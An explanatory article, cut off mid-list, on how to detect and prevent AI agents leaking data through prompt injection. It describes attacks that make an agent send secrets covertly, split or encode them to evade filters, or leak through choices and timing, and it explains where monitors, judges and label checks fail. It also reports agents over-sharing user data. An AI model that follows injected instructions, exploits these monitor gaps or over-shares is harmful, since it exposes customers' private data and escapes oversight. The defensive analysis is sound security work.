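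A victim might not notice this kind of theft. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes an earlier attack demonstrated by Varonis, which used a flaw that Microsoft has also fixed. The attack continued after the user closed the chat, and security software on the user's device did not detect it. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than the researchers' statement, because Microsoft runs the servers and can search their logs.

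### How often the reply looks harmless

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's reply looks normal while data leaves by another route. The eBay team built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent automatically previewed any web page the user mentioned. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a page containing an instruction to send a secret from the agent's context to a server the researchers controlled.

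The researchers put the instruction in four parts of the page, with and without a redirect from another address. They also asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

Many studies of prompt injection judge success by what the model writes. Lan and colleagues instead used network traffic, counting an attack as successful if a request reached their server. This happened in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless. A detector that read only the replies would have missed about 402 of the 423 leaks, for a recall of at most 5%.

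Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to recognise. A request reached the server in about 77% of the runs with a split secret and 99% of the others. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26.3% of the split runs and 96.7% of the others. The paper also reports 15.8% for the first three requests in the split runs. By the paper's definition, that figure can't be lower than the one for the first request alone, so at least one of the two is wrong.

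In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the researchers' server, which Lan and colleagues describe as a false positive rate of zero. These runs support using traffic to measure leaks in an experiment, but they do not show that a traffic monitor would avoid false alarms in practice. The harmless pages gave the agent no reason to contact that server, and the researchers knew which server to watch. A company doesn't know the attacker's address in advance and has to pick out the bad request from the legitimate ones.

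The researchers then tested defences on a version of the attack that had always worked, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
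| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The list of permitted domains has the clearest result, because the agent tried to send the data every time and the software blocked every attempt. However, the researchers deliberately chose a server that was obviously not on the list. In EchoLeak, the data left through a permitted Microsoft service, so a list like this would not have stopped it.

The results for the two filters are hard to interpret. A filter that inspects finished requests should not affect how often the agent tries to send one, yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when the filter is active, but they do not explain how the filter would cause this. The second filter had no attempts to block, so the test provides little evidence of how well it works.

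The 88.1% success rate is not a reliable estimate for commercial agents. Lan and colleagues tested one small model with a minimal system prompt and placed the secret directly in its context, which made the attack easier. They expect stronger models to be at least as vulnerable because those models follow instructions better, but they did not test any. They recorded only web requests, so they would have missed a leak through domain-name lookups, like the one in SalesBleed.

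## Scanning outputs and tool calls for sensitive content

Software can check an agent's message just before it leaves, either by looking for sensitive content or by checking where the message is going.

A good detector would let the online shop's support agent email a customer, Ana, to say that her parcel is on its way to her home address and to give her a 14-digit tracking number. It would stop an email that a prompt injection had made the agent write, sending Ana's name, address, telephone number and payment card number to a stranger.

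### Card numbers and the Luhn check

The simplest detectors search for text in a known format. Payment card numbers usually have 13 to 16 digits, but a search for any run of that length would also flag Ana's tracking number. A checksum removes most of these false alarms, because the last digit of a card number depends on the others. The Luhn check works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
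2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add everything up. The number is valid only if the total is a multiple of 10.

The well-known test number 4242 4242 4242 4242 has eight 4s, each of which doubles to 8, and eight 2s, which stay the same. The total is 64 + 16 = 80, so the number passes. Changing any one digit makes it fail.

About one in ten random numbers passes the check, so using it would prevent roughly 90% of the false alarms from tracking numbers. But it can't distinguish a working card number from a test number, and many sensitive numbers, including telephone numbers, have no check digit.

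### Matching the shop's own records and documents

The shop can also search outgoing emails for the specific data it holds. It removes spaces and punctuation from each customer's telephone and card numbers and stores a hash of each one. The detector hashes the numbers in an outgoing email in the same way and looks for them among the stored hashes. It flags only numbers that belong to customers, such as Ana's telephone number.

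The detector can store hashes of the database's values instead of a readable copy. But plain hashes protect telephone numbers poorly, because a thief could hash every possible number and compare the results. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation prevents this.

If the shop also records who owns each entry, the detector can compare the owner with the recipient and catch accidental leaks between customers that a list of approved recipients misses.

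For longer texts, such as an internal refund policy, the shop can use document fingerprints. Software splits the document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and stores a hash of each. A text of n words has n − 4 such sequences. If the agent copies a 60-word paragraph into a 100-word email, 56 of the email's 96 sequences match, or 58%. Changing one word in the middle of the paragraph removes only five matches, so the copying is still obvious, but a thorough rewrite leaves no matches.

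### Entropy tests for keys and passwords

Many passwords and access keys have no fixed format, but they tend to look random. An entropy test uses the same formula as GradSentry, without normalising the result, to measure how evenly a string uses its characters:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the string that each character makes up. A string of 32 different characters scores 5 bits.

Lan and colleagues tested a random-string filter that blocked any URL value longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0 bits. They chose the entropy threshold because access keys typically score between 4.5 and 5.5.

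The formula leaves some large gaps. A string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, so no value of 16 characters or fewer can exceed 4.0. A hexadecimal key can't exceed 4.0 at any length, because it uses only 16 different symbols. The sample key in Lan and colleagues' paper, "SECRET_API_KEY_12345", scores about 3.85, so the filter would let it through even if it appeared whole. Lowering the threshold would catch more keys but also flag more harmless identifiers.

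### Classifiers of personal data

Names and addresses have no checksum and don't look like random strings, so detectors such as Microsoft's Presidio find them with trained models that label words as names, places and so on. Presidio doesn't check who the recipient is, so it would probably flag both emails about Ana.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured how much worse filtering works when it ignores who receives the data. They simulated 485 tasks in which several agents work together and only some of the agents are allowed to receive certain data. Their filter, RECONS, removes a sensitive item only if the recipient isn't entitled to it.

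| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Permitted disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | Not applicable |
| Presidio | 35.5% | Not reported |
| Remove everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Checking the recipient preserved far more legitimate messages with almost no loss of protection. The check depends on a list of who may receive each item. The test scenarios supplied this list, but a real company would have to write its own. The filter also can't remove items its detector misses, which made up 95.5% of the disclosures that got past RECONS.

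A language model can apply rules that are hard to express as patterns. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) gave a model a 106-line policy in plain language and had it decide whether to allow a message, block it or send it for review. The model stopped 96.5% of the messages it should have stopped, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. With the same policy, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, stopped only 64.1%, with a false positive rate of 14.7%.

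Park and colleagues tested the method on requests that developers send to a coding agent, not on messages that an agent sends. Some of the test messages were prompt injections that contained no sensitive data. The results therefore give only a rough idea of how well the method would work on the shop's emails.

### Canary tokens

A canary token is a fake secret that a defender plants among real ones. The shop could add invented customers to its database. Nobody has a legitimate reason to email their details, so finding them outside the shop is strong evidence of a leak.

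Some canaries, such as *Canarytokens* from the security company Thinkst, contact a server when someone triggers them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that this fails if the thief is offline or if a service strips out the active content, as often happens when people feed documents to a language model. Even when it works, the alert may come only after the data has left. Scanning outgoing messages for the fake details can stop a message before it is sent.

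A canary is useful only if the thief takes it. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for a thief who picks one item at random. With m real secrets, k canaries and a detector that misses a share β of leaked canaries, the chance of detection is

k(1 − β) / (m + k)

Four fake keys alongside one real key give a 79% chance of detecting the leak of a single key if β, the chance of missing a leaked canary, is 1%. Ten fake customers among 10,000 real ones give only a 0.1% chance of detecting the leak of a single record, but they would be much more useful against a thief who copies the whole database. The formula also assumes that the thief can't tell which secrets are real, and an attacker who knows which key a tool uses can avoid the canaries.

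In Chauhan and Revankar's tests, a canary detector caught 30% of single-message attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. It caught only 6% of 50 invented conversations in which data leaked over many turns. The researchers did not test leaks through tool-call arguments, the route that matters for the shop's emails.

### Checking the destination

The shop could compare the recipient of each email with the address on the customer's order. This would block the email to the stranger whatever the body contained, but it would not stop the agent from sending Ana someone else's details.

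The table compares the detectors on Ana's two emails and on a third email that summarizes her record for the stranger in different words.

| Detector | Delivery email to Ana | Ana's record to a stranger | Reworded record to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card pattern with Luhn check | 10% chance of a false alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Hashed records, comparing owner and recipient | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm unless an exact detail remains |
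| Fingerprints of internal documents | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Entropy test | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Personal-data classifier | False alarm | Alarm | Alarm if a name or address remains |
| Canary tokens | No alarm | No alarm, as Ana is a real customer | No alarm |
| Recipient check | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The usual destination check for web requests is an allow-list, which permits only certain domains. It can fail when a permitted service passes data on, as in EchoLeak, and Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can also take over legitimate sites. A strict list also blocks many harmless pages, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking.

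OpenAI therefore checks the exact web address instead of the domain. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts builds an index of public addresses. Before an agent automatically opens a page or loads an image, software looks for the full address in this index. If the address is there, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

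This works because an address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If an injected instruction made the agent add Ana's telephone number to an address, the resulting address would almost certainly not be in the index. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the system may show the user the information that would be sent and require the user to confirm it.

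The check covers only data hidden in the address itself, and OpenAI does not claim that it makes a page's content trustworthy. The January post gives no figures for how many leaks it stops or how often it questions a harmless link. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible through the choice of which public addresses to open. A check like this has to cover every product that can open a link, and the blog notes that an earlier version of OpenAI's protection was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

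### Aegis and the cost of false alarms

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source program that checks tool calls before they run. Aegis pauses the agent, extracts the text from the call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns for risks such as database attacks, sensitive files and personal data. It then applies the company's own rules. Finally, it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for up to five minutes for a person to decide.

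In the March 2026 tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with 669 milliseconds for Park and colleagues' language model. At those speeds, checking 50 calls would take about 0.4 seconds with Aegis and about 33 seconds with the language model.

Only two of the 48 attacks in the set were data exfiltration, and a detector that caught half of all such attacks would have a 25% chance of catching both. The exfiltration pattern also requires more than 5 kilobytes of data going to an outside address, so it could miss Ana's record, which might be only a few hundred bytes.

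A separate pattern for personal data could still catch Ana's record. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, Aegis holds a support agent's email that contains a social security number and a card number. It also reports an email address as personal data, and the only one in the call is the recipient's. If a recipient's address were enough to hold a call, Aegis would hold every email the shop sends. Its card pattern has no Luhn check, so it would match Ana's tracking number. Yuan and colleagues mention database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing among the 500 harmless calls, but not customer emails, so the shop's false positive rate could be much higher than 1.2%.

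At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, Aegis would raise about 120 false alarms a day if the shop's agents made 10,000 harmless calls. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take four hours. Because the 1.2% estimate comes from only 500 calls, the true rate for similar calls could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%, or roughly 55 to 260 false alarms a day.

For a task that needs 50 calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is

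1 − (1 − 0.012)⁵⁰ ≈ 45%

if errors are independent. They probably aren't, since all six false positives came from database queries containing the word "OR". A task with many such queries could set off several alarms, while most other tasks set off none. The average would still be 0.6 alarms per task, but fewer than 45% of tasks would have one. Yuan and colleagues suggest making an exception for the tool concerned, which is a practical fix when the errors share a cause.

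### Summaries, translations and encoded text

An agent can disclose information without repeating the original text. For example, it can summarise, translate or encode a medical record, and a detector that searches for particular strings may miss the disclosure.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this problem on 1,000 excerpts from the records of agents handling medical, financial, legal and corporate data.

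| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 8% | 0% |
| Canaries and structured patterns, such as card numbers with a Luhn check | 18% | 0.2% |
| Language-model judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

At least one of the last two false positive rates looks wrong. If the combined method flags everything any of its parts flags, it can't have fewer false positives than the judge alone. Elsewhere, the paper gives 4.8% for the judge too. Either way, the judge caught about five times as many leaks as the patterns did. El Yagoubi and colleagues set the judge's threshold using English text and say other languages may need a different one.

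The 18% figure comes from patterns that looked for general formats, not the actual values in each record, so it doesn't show how well the shop's hashed records would work. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports a much better result for exact matching, which found 88 of the 100 outputs that contained leaks in a labelled set of 200. The 12 it missed still disclosed useful information. Recall evidently depends on the kind of data an agent handles and how often it copies that data word for word, so the shop would need to test a detector on its own emails.

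Other tests also favour judges that consider meaning. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a calibrated judge had a recall of 97.8% on one model's outputs and 94.9% on another's, with precision above 97%. However, *Beyond Refusal* (2026) reports that existing safety classifiers fail to detect leaks of meaning.

The better recall comes with more false alarms. At a false positive rate of 4.8%, a judge would flag 480 of the shop's 10,000 harmless calls each day, while patterns with a rate of 0.2% would flag 20. The shop could send the judge fewer calls by first allowing those that can't send data outside.

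Encoding can hide a secret even from a detector that has the exact secret to search for. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that covertly encoded outputs evade detectors that read only the output. In tests that included encoded text, *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that searching for the literal secret reduced successful leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An allow-list of destinations does not depend on the content, but it is impractical if the agent must be free to contact new ones. The shop would then need another safeguard, such as labels that stay with the data when the agent rewrites it.

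## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and keeps them attached when an agent copies, summarises or translates it. Before a tool call runs, software checks the labels instead of searching the text, so rewording a customer's record does not hide it. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s for ordinary programs.

Each piece of data has a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written it. The two labels are independent, so a stranger's email is untrusted even if it contains nothing secret, and a customer's record written entirely by the shop is still secret.

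### The rule applied to the support agent

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how labels combine. If an agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔, called the join, gives the strictest combination of the two. For trust, z is trusted only if x and y both are. For secrecy, let S be the set of people who may read something. Then

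S(z) = S(x) ∩ S(y)

If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

Software then compares the labels with what the sink may receive. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allow a call that sends data to recipients R if

the context is trusted, or R ⊆ S

If the context is trusted, no outsider's text has influenced the decision to make the call, so a prompt injection can't have caused the call. If R ⊆ S, every recipient is already allowed to read the data.

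The table shows how this rule applies to Ana's question about her late parcel and to the injected instruction to email her record to a stranger. In the table, Ana's message counts as trusted.

| Step | New data or recipient | Context afterwards | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the shop's instructions | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone | None |
| Read Ana's message | Trusted, Ana and the shop | Trusted, Ana and the shop | None |
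| Look up her order | Trusted, Ana and the shop | Trusted, Ana and the shop | None |
| Request the tracking page | Recipient: delivery company | Unchanged | Allowed, because the context is trusted |
| Read the tracking page | Untrusted, anyone | Untrusted, Ana and the shop | None |
| Email Ana | Recipient: Ana | Unchanged | Allowed, because Ana may read the data |
| Email the stranger | Recipient: the stranger | Unchanged | Blocked, because both conditions fail |

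A shop could insist on both conditions, but the agent could then neither request the tracking page nor email Ana after reading it.

The looser rule can still miss accidental leaks. Until the agent opens the tracking page, its context is trusted, so it could send Ana another customer's order by mistake and pass the check. To catch such leaks, the shop would have to require R ⊆ S for every email. But if the agent then looked up a second customer, Ben, the permitted readers would shrink to {Ana, shop} ∩ {Ben, shop} = {shop}, and the agent couldn't email either customer for the rest of the conversation.

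### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, software can track which variables go into each calculation. A language model, however, computes every token from its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context affected the result. The safe assumption is that each output depends on everything in the context, so a single untrusted page makes all later output untrusted.

Costa and colleagues measured how much enforcing labels reduces task completion on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, and the same agent completed 37.5% when they enforced labels on it.

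One remedy is to look for the part of the context that influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from that part alone, so that it inherits fewer labels. Another is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses tool calls. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed doing this with two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model that has no tools.

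### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, adds labels to this two-model design. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Ana's parcel, the program might be:

```
order = look_up_order("4417")
page = open_page(order.tracking_link)
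status = ask_reader("What is the delivery status?", page)
send_email(to=order.email, body=status)
```

An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, and `status` inherits the tags of `page`, so it remains untrusted no matter how the model words it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

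An instruction hidden in the tracking page can change the text of `status`, so Ana might receive a false message. But the instruction can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the privileged model fixed both before anyone opened the page. The tags matter most when a program takes something sensitive, such as the recipient's address, from untrusted text. An attacker could then substitute another address, and only a policy that checks where the address came from would stop the email.

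Planning in advance is difficult when the next step depends on what the agent finds. For example, an agent can't write a program for the items on a to-do list before reading the list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These agents' programs needed about 40 branches on average to cover what might appear, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use fake buttons to steer them into a branch of the attacker's choice, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

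### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, chooses one tool call at a time, so it can react to results. It hides data from the planning model only when showing that data would make the context's label stricter.

When the support agent opens the tracking page, FIDES compares the page's label with the context's. The page is untrusted and the context is trusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, such as `#open_page_0`. The planning model can use a quarantined model to summarise the text, and the summary is stored in another variable, `#query_llm_0`. The planning model can then request an email to Ana with `#query_llm_0` as the body. FIDES replaces that name with the summary and its label just before the policy check, so the context stays trusted throughout.

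If the planning model's next step depends on the hidden text, the model can inspect the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label. As a compromise, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or choosing from a fixed list. The label records this restriction, and a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The answer can still be wrong if the page contains false information. Costa and colleagues did not use these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests.

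Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026, as it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental.

### Results on AgentDojo

The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
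| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected the three and concluded that these were not real injections.

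Since the checks alone stopped every attack, hiding data in variables mainly helps the agent complete more tasks. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent that was also subject to label checks. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the basic agent with checks.

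Later reruns of CaMeL show a similar trade-off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. It completed 37.5% with its policies on, and 67% and 71% with them off. There are only 16 banking tasks, so these percentages are rough.

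Garby and colleagues also found that only 5 of 622 attacks on CaMeL succeeded with its policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so planning in advance was enough to stop it. On this benchmark, the policies stopped a few more attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

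Their own agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Randori can mark particular untrusted data as acceptable when it writes its program, before it reads any of that data. In both successful attacks, Randori was asked to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A label could stop this only by also blocking files that hadn't been tampered with.

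Good results on AgentDojo may not carry over to harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, found that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks struggled. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDyn, but that the agent completed no tasks either. A low attack success rate means little unless the agent also completes its tasks. *AutoDojo* adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks.

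### Asking a person to approve exceptions

When a call fails the check, an agent can ask a person to approve it instead of blocking it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that such an agent is fairly compared with agents that ask before every consequential action, as some coding assistants do. They counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, an ordinary agent with labels needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

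Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, gives the planning model the policies and the current label so it can avoid opening hidden data unnecessarily. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which marks the data as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the person overlooks an injected instruction in the email, the agent can act on it without asking again.

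Kolluri and colleagues assume in their counts that people approve harmless requests and stop attacks. They acknowledge that frequent requests, like frequent link warnings, can make people careless. Fewer requests should help, but the experiments involved no real reviewers.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

A check that works correctly will still give the wrong answer if the data is mislabeled. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear test of the mechanism, but a real developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The shop's database looks trustworthy, for example, but a customer can put an instruction in it through the address field. A public support agent arguably shouldn't treat its customers' messages as trusted either.

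Labels can also get lost when an agent saves data or passes it to another agent. If the agent saves a note about Ana and opens it a week later, the note needs to still have its original label. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL so that labelled data travels separately from instructions and keeps its labels when it reaches the next agent.

A developer may also overlook a sink. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's reply to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, though they note that a developer can check replies too. But a reply can contain an image whose address carries private data, as in EchoLeak. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that work across many requests, applies the label check to everything the agent displays.

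### Leaks through choices and timing

An agent can reveal a secret by what it does, without sending the secret anywhere. Suppose it opens one public page if Ana paid by card and another if she didn't. Neither address contains her data, but anyone who can see which page it opened learns whether she paid by card. Revealing a 16-digit card number this way would take about 53 such choices.

FIDES does not prevent someone from inferring information from the order of an agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies a property called explicit secrecy, which covers only data that moves directly into a sink. Blocking such inferences would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. The proof also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

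CaMeL tracks some of these choices, but Garby and colleagues found that it can miss what a program reveals by skipping a step. For example, a program can set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. An email that depends on the variable can then reveal that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the loop that reruns failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

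An attacker would first need to get the planning model to write such a program, which is difficult because that model doesn't read untrusted text directly. Both CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planning model is trustworthy.

### AgentRaft and over-sharing without an attacker

Label checks can also let an agent send more data than the user asked for. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor the payment date from a transaction record, and the agent sends the whole record, including the card number. The call passes the check if the auditor is allowed to read the record or if the context is trusted.

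Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, built a tool that tests agents for this kind of mistake before release. They define over-shared data as

D(over-shared) = D(sent) \ (D(requested) ∪ D(needed))

where \ means "except" and all the data comes from the user's own files or accounts. AgentRaft works in four steps:

1. Compare the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools to find which can pass data to which, and use a language model to discard implausible pairs.
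2. List every chain from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data to a third party, and write five ordinary requests for each chain. Each request names the fields the user wants to share.
3. Run the requests and follow the other fields through the chain, including any that the agent has reworded.
4. Have three language models vote on whether the task needed each extra field that the agent sent.

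The researchers studied 6,675 published tools and used them to design four test agents. AgentRaft flagged 319 of the 474 chains it tested, and human reviewers confirmed over-sharing in 295, a precision of 92.5%.

The paper also reports that AgentRaft covered 98.7% of affected chains with 150 requests. This means it found 75 of the 76 chains that it had already found in one agent in the main experiment, so the figure does not measure recall. Lin and colleagues give no overall recall because they had no complete list of affected chains.

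They then tested five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with simulated tools. Over-sharing occurred in 759 of 2,337 chain tests (32.5%) and in 2,896 of the 11,009 individual runs that followed the intended chain (26.3%). The rate for individual runs ranged from 11.7% for Claude Code to 33.6% for Codex. All five agents used the same DeepSeek model, so these differences reflect the software around the model, not the models that the products normally use. Every request also asked for only part of a record, which gave the agent an opportunity to over-share, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

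The shop could prevent some over-sharing by labelling each field separately, so that an auditor may read payment dates but not card numbers. It would still need to decide which fields each recipient should get, and that can change from one request to the next.

### Detecting a forbidden flow and preventing it

AgentRaft detects over-sharing in tests, whereas CaMeL and FIDES can prevent a leak because they check each call before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT examines CaMeL's program even earlier, before any tool runs, looking for paths that would break a rule, for example by sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can rewrite the program. CaMeLoT considers more paths than the program would take, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

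In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct data flows from an agent's logs after the agent has finished. Their system, NeuroTaint, compares meanings to find reworded data. To test whether a web page influenced a tool call, it replaces the page with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. It also follows data that an agent saves in one session and uses in another. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%.

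FIDES scored much lower on the same benchmark, with an F1 of 0.522 against 0.928. But the benchmark measures how well a system identifies flows, including those that are harmless in context, whereas Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block calls that break a policy. The scores therefore don't show which system would stop more leaks.

An audit of the logs can help the shop find out whose data left, correct a wrong label and warn the affected customers, but it can't recall an email that has already gone out. To avoid stopping legitimate emails, the shop could set new label checks to only record violations at first, fix the labels that cause false alarms, and then start blocking calls.

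## Judging an agent's behaviour for signs of a leak

Label checks depend on someone labelling the data and writing rules for it. Other detectors examine the agent's behaviour. They might flag the support agent's email to a stranger because nobody asked for it, or because the agent has never emailed a stranger before, even if Ana's record has no label and the email rewords it completely.

### A second model as judge

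AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of security tools for agents that Meta released in April 2025. It gives a second language model the user's original request, along with the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and output. If these depart from the request, LlamaFirewall stops the agent, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. According to Meta's documentation, the second model works from a few examples in its prompt, so developers don't have to train it for each agent.

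Ana asked why her parcel was late. Looking up her order and opening the tracking page serve that request, but sending her record to a stranger does not. The judge can conclude this without a list of approved recipients.

On Meta's own dataset, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

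In March 2026, Anthropic described a judge that can block actions by Claude Code, its coding agent. The judge doesn't check simple actions such as reading a file. In one example, an agent tried to share a script by posting it on an outside service, and the judge blocked this as exfiltration because the user might consider the script confidential.

According to samsen-knowledge, a set of notes on Anthropic's post, this judge sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't persuade the judge to accept a bad action. AlignmentCheck includes the reasoning, which may reveal that an injected instruction has changed the agent's goal but may also contain a persuasive excuse.

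To save time, Anthropic's judge first gives a one-word verdict, and only calls it flags go to a second stage, where it reasons at length. gu-log (2026), another summary of the post, reports that the second stage cut the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but that it also cleared some bad calls, raising the miss rate on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts from 1.8% to 5.7%. If one call in 1,000 were a leak, the second stage would raise the share of flagged calls that are leaks from about 1% to about 19%.

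The judge missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the judge missed 81.0% of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and stopped 19.8% of 111 permitted ones. Some of the missed actions were of types that are never sent to the judge, but it also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions in the high-risk category it is meant to examine. The test did not measure leaks, and it used invented scenarios that varied how many things an action could affect and how risky the setting was.

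The alternative to an automatic judge is often a person who is asked to approve each action. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

### Rerunning the agent without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, detect injected instructions by running the model a second time. If the agent would make the same tool call without knowing what the user wanted, something in the tool results probably prompted it. The method works like this:

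1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual.
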